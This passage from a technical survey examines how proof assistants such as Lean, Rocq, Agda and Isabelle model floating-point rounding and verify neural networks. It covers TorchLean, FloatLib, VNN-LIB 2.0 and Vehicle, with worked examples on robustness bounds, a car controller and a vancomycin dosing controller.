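To prove such bounds, a library has to connect the bits in a computer to real numbers. Flocq, a Rocq library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond, treats rounding as a function R from the reals to the reals, and FloatLib follows it. For a format with P significant bits, choose the integer e so that 2ᵉ⁻¹ ≤ |x| < 2ᵉ. Away from the smallest numbers, neighbouring values near x are 2ᵉ⁻ᴾ apart, and

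R(x) = 2ᵉ⁻ᴾ · round(x/2ᵉ⁻ᴾ),

where "round" gives the nearest integer and chooses the even one in a tie. In the first example, P = 16 and the product is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, so e = 0. Dividing by 2⁻¹⁶ gives 65,535.75, which rounds to 65,536, and multiplying back gives 1.

The two ways of computing ax + b are now two different real expressions:

- with two roundings, R(R(ax) + b);
- with one rounding, R(ax + b).

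FloatLib proves that R(x) differs from x by at most half the spacing around x. It also proves that its addition, subtraction, multiplication and fused multiply-add return bits that represent R of the exact result, if the inputs and the output are finite. R has no largest value, so it can't describe overflow. FloatLib also assigns the real number 0 to an infinite result, just as mathlib assigns a derivative of 0 where none exists. Without the finiteness condition, an overflowed score would count as 0.

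George and colleagues use mathlib's real numbers for these theorems, so the repair also relies on a real analysis library. Rational numbers would be enough for theorems about rounding in addition and multiplication, but not in square roots, exponentials or operator norms. According to LeanDojo's *Float32 Soundness*, TorchLean likewise has theorems that widen real-valued enclosures enough to cover 32-bit floating-point execution.

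R is a definition for use in proofs. The code that runs works on integers and bits, and FloatLib includes a proof that its fast versions return the same bits as a slower reference version. This software arithmetic is slower than SoftFloat, an established C library. In George and colleagues' test, a 32-bit addition took 139 nanoseconds, compared with 23 for SoftFloat.

### Lean's own floating-point numbers

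Lean programs have long been able to use the processor's floating-point numbers, but according to an earlier version of the Lean manual, the kernel could not compute with them or reason about them without extra axioms. Lean 4.33.0 changed this by adding logical models of the 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point types. The released version of FloatLib uses Lean 4.34.0.

Lean's *Floating-Point Numbers* describes Lean's floating-point models as bit patterns with definitions of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and comparison. The kernel can now check an equation such as 0.0 = 0.0 + 0.0 by calculation. In principle, it can also check the output of a small ReLU network at a given floating-point input, including every rounding. Compiled programs still use the processor's fast arithmetic.

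The modelled operations don't include the exponential, so the kernel can't evaluate a sigmoid this way. Sine is also opaque, so the kernel can't confirm that sin(0.0) = 0.0. A user can still prove the equation with `native_decide`, which records the answer as an axiom.

The models have been tested extensively against the processor's arithmetic, but not proved to match it. Lean's developers advise against building a library directly on the models. They recommend developing a separate library, proving that its operations agree with the models, and transferring its theorems. FloatLib has begun to do this for addition, subtraction and square roots. Its list of such proofs doesn't yet include multiplication, which a neuron needs for every weight.

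## Can one definition of a network serve proof, bounds and execution?

One definition can serve all three if it leaves the number type open. A ReLU layer needs only addition, multiplication and a maximum, so its definition works for any number type with these operations. Theorems carry over to fewer types, because the type must also satisfy the laws that the proof uses. Brucker and Stell's networks in Isabelle and Cipollina and colleagues' Hopfield networks in Lean both leave the type of the weights open. George and colleagues built all of TorchLean, their Lean library for training and verifying networks, around an open number type.

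### One formula, five readings

TorchLean can read a network over real numbers, real numbers with rounding, bit-level 32-bit floats, intervals or affine bounds. Here is what the five readings do to

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − x.

| Number type | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1/10 | 2 |
| Rounded real numbers | the 32-bit number nearest to 1/10 | 2 − 2⁻²³ |
| Bit-level 32-bit floats | the same number | 2 − 2⁻²³ |
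| Intervals | [−1, 1] | [0, 4] |
| Affine bounds | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2 |

For x between −1 and 1, x + 2 is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and ReLU(x + 2) − x is exactly 2. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding x + 2 can lose some of the last digits of x, which leaves a small error after the subtraction. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x + 2) in [1, 3] and subtracts [−1, 1], which gives [0, 4] because it ignores that both ranges come from the same x. Affine bounds keep each value between two expressions of the form Mx + b, so x cancels and the result is again 2.

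The affine bound is correct for real numbers, but the floating-point result falls outside it. A shared definition guarantees that the bound and the program refer to the same formula, but proving that their values are close requires a theorem about rounding.

The definition also works only with certain number types. For example, a sigmoid network can't be defined over the rational numbers, because the sigmoid uses the exponential function, which gives an irrational result for every nonzero rational input. TorchLean can call the external library Arb to compute rigorous intervals around exponentials, but Lean doesn't check Arb's results.

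### Tensors with their shape in the type

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. TorchLean's definition has two cases:

- A tensor with no dimensions is a single number.
- A tensor whose first dimension has size n is a function that returns a smaller tensor for each index from 0 to n − 1.

A 2 × 3 matrix is therefore a function from two indices to rows, and each row is a function from three indices to numbers. The shape is part of the type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together.

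Representing tensors as functions is convenient for proofs but becomes slow after many updates, because each training step wraps another function around the last one. TorchLean can copy the values into an array that represents the same tensor.

Checking shapes doesn't catch every mistake. Suppose a program adds the bias (1, 5) to a table of zeros with one row per example and one column per class. With two examples and two classes, both rows should be (1, 5), but adding the bias along the wrong dimension gives (1, 1) and (5, 5). Both results are 2 × 2, so checking the shape doesn't reveal the mistake. TorchLean makes the programmer write out how the bias is expanded, so the mistake is at least visible in the program.

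### From a program to a graph

TorchLean converts a model into a graph, which is a list of operations that each use only earlier results. The programs that run the network, compute its gradients and bound its outputs can all use this graph. George and colleagues proved that the conversion preserves the results for a simple class of programs that only compute outputs. They leave arbitrary programs to future work.

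Imported networks have a weaker connection to their source. TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes a Python command that captures a PyTorch model as a graph and checks its structure and types. These checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python program.

### What backpropagation computes

Let D be the derivative of a network G at an input x, the linear map from small input changes to approximate output changes. Backpropagation works in the opposite direction. It starts with a weight for each output, collected in a vector v, and computes

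backprop(G, x, v) = Dᵀv.

Dᵀ, the transpose of D, is also called its adjoint. If there is only one output and v = 1, the result is the gradient.

For example, take y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1/2). Backpropagation starts with 1 and multiplies it by the factor 2. ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged because its input, 1/2, is positive. The subtraction gives 2 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, so the gradient is (2, −2).

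George and colleagues proved the equation for graphs of any size over the real numbers, under two conditions. The shapes in the graph must fit together, and every operation must have a derivative whose transpose matches the operation's backpropagation rule. They proved the second condition separately for many operations, including convolution, sigmoid and softmax.

The proof has an algebraic part and an analytic part. The algebraic part shows that, for every input change u and output weighting v,

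forward(u)·v = u·backward(v),

where "forward" pushes a change through the graph and "backward" is backpropagation. This needs only the laws of addition and multiplication, so it also works over the rationals. The analytic part uses mathlib to prove that "forward" is the derivative, and this requires the reals.

George and colleagues list floating-point numbers among the types that the algebraic part covers. These numbers have the required operations but don't obey the required laws, so the equation can fail. For a neuron that multiplies by w, the equation becomes (wu)v = u(wv). In 32-bit arithmetic with w = u = 2¹⁰⁰ and v = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the left side overflows to infinity and the right side is 2¹⁰⁰.

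### ReLU at 0

ReLU has no derivative at 0, so for ReLU networks the theorem assumes that no ReLU receives exactly 0. The program still has to return a value at 0, so TorchLean uses a fixed convention, which it doesn't present as a derivative.

No choice of convention would make the assumption unnecessary. Suppose backpropagation uses the slope c for ReLU at 0. The function

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

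has derivative 1, and backpropagation gives 2c at x = 0, so c would have to be 1/2. But we can also write

x = ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x)),

where backpropagation gives 2c². With c = 1/2 this is 1/2, which is wrong.

Since the paper was published, TorchLean has gained a tactic that proves a handwritten gradient rule correct. The example in TorchLean's documentation proves the rule for softplus, using mathlib's rules of calculus where Certigrad relied on axioms.

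### Connecting the two floating-point models

TorchLean's rounded real numbers suit proofs about error but cannot run, while its bit-level floats run but are awkward to reason about.

George and colleagues proved that the two models agree, first for each basic operation, as in FloatLib, and then for whole expressions. A user can therefore prove an error bound with real numbers and apply it to the bit-level calculation, provided no step overflows or produces infinity or "not a number".

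The theorem relates two definitions inside Lean. Applying it to a processor or graphics card requires assuming that the hardware follows the bit-level model, which people can test for a particular machine. TorchLean now gets its bit-level arithmetic from FloatLib.

### What the reported checks prove

The paper's first robustness test uses a classifier for 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits. The classifier has 64 inputs, ten output scores and no hidden layer. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and a checker written in Lean certified 318 of them as robust when every pixel can change by up to ε = 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

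This is an easy case. If class i leads class j by m, the smallest lead anywhere in the ball is

m − ε·Σₖ |wᵢₖ − wⱼₖ|,

where wᵢₖ is the weight from pixel k to class i. Exact fractions would settle robustness for this classifier without any real analysis.

A harder test uses 30 questions about networks for the larger MNIST digits, in the format of the annual solver competition VNN-COMP.

| Method | Where it runs | Questions proved | Time |
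|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Affine bounds (CROWN) | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Affine bounds with tuned slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | External, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | External, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

All of these methods overestimate how far the outputs can move, so a property they fail to prove may still hold. The external tool's 13 results would count as Lean results only if the Lean checker accepted the tool's bounds.

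George and colleagues describe the Lean rows as "Lean-verified", but the Lean program that produced them used the processor's floating-point numbers. Rounding could make one of its bounds slightly too tight, and Lean's kernel did not repeat the calculation. TorchLean's documentation more carefully distinguishes a checker's acceptance of a certificate from a guarantee about the network. The guarantee also needs a theorem that acceptance implies the network has the property. A Lean proof also needs kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate.

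The six results are good evidence of robustness, but they aren't theorems, because a theorem about acceptance in exact arithmetic doesn't apply to a run that rounds. To get theorems, one could repeat the calculation with fractions, or with intervals rounded outwards, and have the kernel check it. A Python script also translates each question for Lean, and an error in the translation would go unnoticed.

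The third test shows how much slower bit-level arithmetic is. One network controls a physical system, and a second should certify the system's stability. One stage of training searches for points where the stability conditions fail. The test ran this search from ten starting points, with one gradient step each. Python took about 0.015 seconds and found nine points with a positive loss, which indicates a possible failure. TorchLean's bit-level floats took about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long, and found seven. TorchLean also computed an upper bound of 0.1869 on the loss over a small box of inputs. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't rule out a failure in the box.

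### A question whose answer depends on the number type

TorchLean's shared definition is in Lean, but most solvers are separate programs that read a network from one file, usually in the ONNX format, and a question about it from another. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a language for such questions. The previous version of the language had no way to specify a number type, so the same question could be about real numbers for one solver and floats for another.

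A question declares the network's inputs and outputs and lists conditions on them. The solver must either find inputs that meet all the conditions or determine that there are none. Two conditions on a single input x show why the number type matters:

- x·x = 2 has the real solution √2 but no 32-bit solution. The 32-bit numbers on either side of √2 have squares that round to just below and just above 2.
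- x + 1 = x has no real solution, but 2²⁴ is a 32-bit solution, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴.

So neither "there is a solution" nor "there is none" carries over from one number type to another.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, every variable has a declared type, such as `float32` or `int32`. The language never converts between types, so adding a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one is an error. Presumably, the constant 0.5 is valid as a `float32` but not as an `int32`.

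The language doesn't define what these types mean. It leaves that to a network theory, which supplies

- the number types and the set of values for each,
- the function that each network file computes, and
- the meaning of arithmetic and comparisons.

This resembles TorchLean's open number type but leaves more open, including the meaning of the network file. If ONNX adds a number format, only the network theory has to change.

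For now, the precision is conditional, because ONNX has no formal definition of what its networks compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date. A network theory assigns exactly one function to each network file, so a theory for `float32` would have to fix the order of addition.

Roy and colleagues added the type `real` so as not to exclude the many existing solvers that treat networks as real functions. A question that uses `real` must use it for all its variables. Whoever writes such a question allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running program. The definition reuses the network files of an existing network theory but replaces its number types and functions with real ones.

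Roy and colleagues also formalised the standard in Agda, although they don't say which type represents the real numbers. The formalisation depends only on Agda's standard library, which has no standard version of the reals, so it must either leave them as a parameter or define its own.

### From one specification to several provers

Daggitt and colleagues wrote the car's specification in Vehicle, a language that keeps the network outside the proof assistant. From one specification, Vehicle generates a loss function for training, queries for a solver and a file for a proof assistant.

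The car's controller has to satisfy |f(s₁, s₂) + 2s₁ − s₂| < 1.25 for sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The network itself reads rescaled inputs, x₀ = (s₁ + 4)/8 and x₁ = (s₂ + 4)/8, and outputs y. Then

2s₁ − s₂ = 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4,

so Vehicle asks Marabou for a violation in either direction, with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25
- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75

If neither question has a solution, the controller satisfies the specification. Vehicle then exports this result for use in the larger proof about the car.

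| Proof assistant | Number type | The network | Marabou's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Rationals | Postulate | Macro that looks up the stored result |
| Rocq | MathComp's reals, or the standard reals on request | Parameter | Axiom, or lemma that looks up the stored result |
| Isabelle | Reals | Parameter | Assumption |
| Imandra | Reals | Opaque function | Axiom |

In each case, the exported file gives the network's type but not its weights, so the proof assistant has nothing to evaluate. This is true even when the number type supports computation. In the Agda file in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, the controller's inputs and outputs are rationals, which Agda can compute with, but the controller itself is only a name with a type. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* suggests that Agda could send inputs to the external network and read back its outputs, but describes this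 as a significant undertaking.

Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file, so that it doesn't have to run Marabou again. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda or Rocq proof should fail. Agda can miss a change made during a session, because it doesn't repeat the check while the proof file stays the same. The Isabelle export has no such check, so the user has to keep it up to date.

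The rational numbers in the Agda export suit ReLU networks. For a network with tanh, the exported statement would be about some other function.

A wrong answer from Marabou would have a similar effect. The axiom that the controller satisfies the inequality cannot introduce a contradiction, because f(s₁, s₂) = s₂ − 2s₁ satisfies it. The theorem about the car would still hold for any controller that satisfies the inequality, but the deployed network might not satisfy it.

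### A missing pair of brackets

Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle's translation could change a specification's meaning, but consider the risk low because the language is small. The Rocq file printed in their paper contains such a change. The Agda file rescales a sensor reading x to (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file has x + 4/8, which is x + 1/2.

For a reading of 3.25, the first formula gives 0.90625 and the second gives 3.75, which is far outside the range that Marabou checked. The printed Rocq axiom is therefore not the property that Marabou verified, but Rocq still accepts the axiom.

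In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report Agda proofs that the translations to loss functions and solver queries are correct. They had not formalised the translation to proof assistants, where this mistake occurs.

### A drug dose and an irrational time

The car's proof needs only linear inequalities, but Daggitt and colleagues also verified a controller whose proof needs real analysis. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The drug concentration must never exceed a limit.

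A dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. Setting the derivative to 0 shows that the peak comes at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The printed file has kₐ = 9/2, kₑ = 7/2, V = 10 and a limit of 30, so the peak is at ln(9/7), an irrational time.

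Marabou cannot handle these exponentials, so the specification replaces them with rational bounds. At the peak, e^(−kₑt) is at most 0.415 and e^(−kₐt) is at least 0.3227. A dose therefore adds at most

0.45 × (0.415 − 0.3227)·D = 0.041535·D,

and a patient whose concentration is c stays within the limit if c + 0.041535·D ≤ 30. This is a linear inequality about the network's output, which Marabou can check. Rocq proves the two bounds with CoqInterval. It also proves, by induction over the doses, that keeping each peak below the limit keeps the concentration below it forever. The proof assumes that each dose comes after the previous one has peaked.

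Marabou's limited support for strict inequalities forced a change to the specification. The exported file asserts the linear inequality only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, it asserts only that the dose is below 1/1000. A dose within that bound could still take a patient who is at the limit about 0.00004 over it.

The proof has about 1,200 lines and uses the standard Rocq reals, because CoqInterval works with those. The Agda export could not have supported this proof. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and its weights never enter Rocq.

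### Why keep large networks outside?

Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, gives six reasons for not putting networks into proof assistants:

- Merely writing down a network with tens of millions of weights may crash the proof assistant, and PyTorch has more than 3,500 operations to define.
- Proof assistants are too slow to generate solver questions about large inputs such as images.
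- They don't support deployment on custom hardware.
- They have no connection to training libraries.
- The work would benefit users of only one proof assistant.
- Most machine learning practitioners don't want to work in one.

TorchLean weakens the objection about training because it trains networks from Lean. On graphics cards it uses LibTorch, the C++ version of PyTorch, but Lean's proofs don't cover that code. The 80,000-fold slowdown with bit-level floats supports Daggitt's concern about speed.

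Size remains the strongest reason to leave the weights out of the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues put the largest network verified entirely in a proof assistant at a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons. For a system like the car or the drug controller, the proof assistant needs only one inequality about the network, so little is lost by omitting the weights. But a bound on the network's rounding error depends on its weights, so the proof assistant cannot derive one from Vehicle's export and would have to assume the bound as well.
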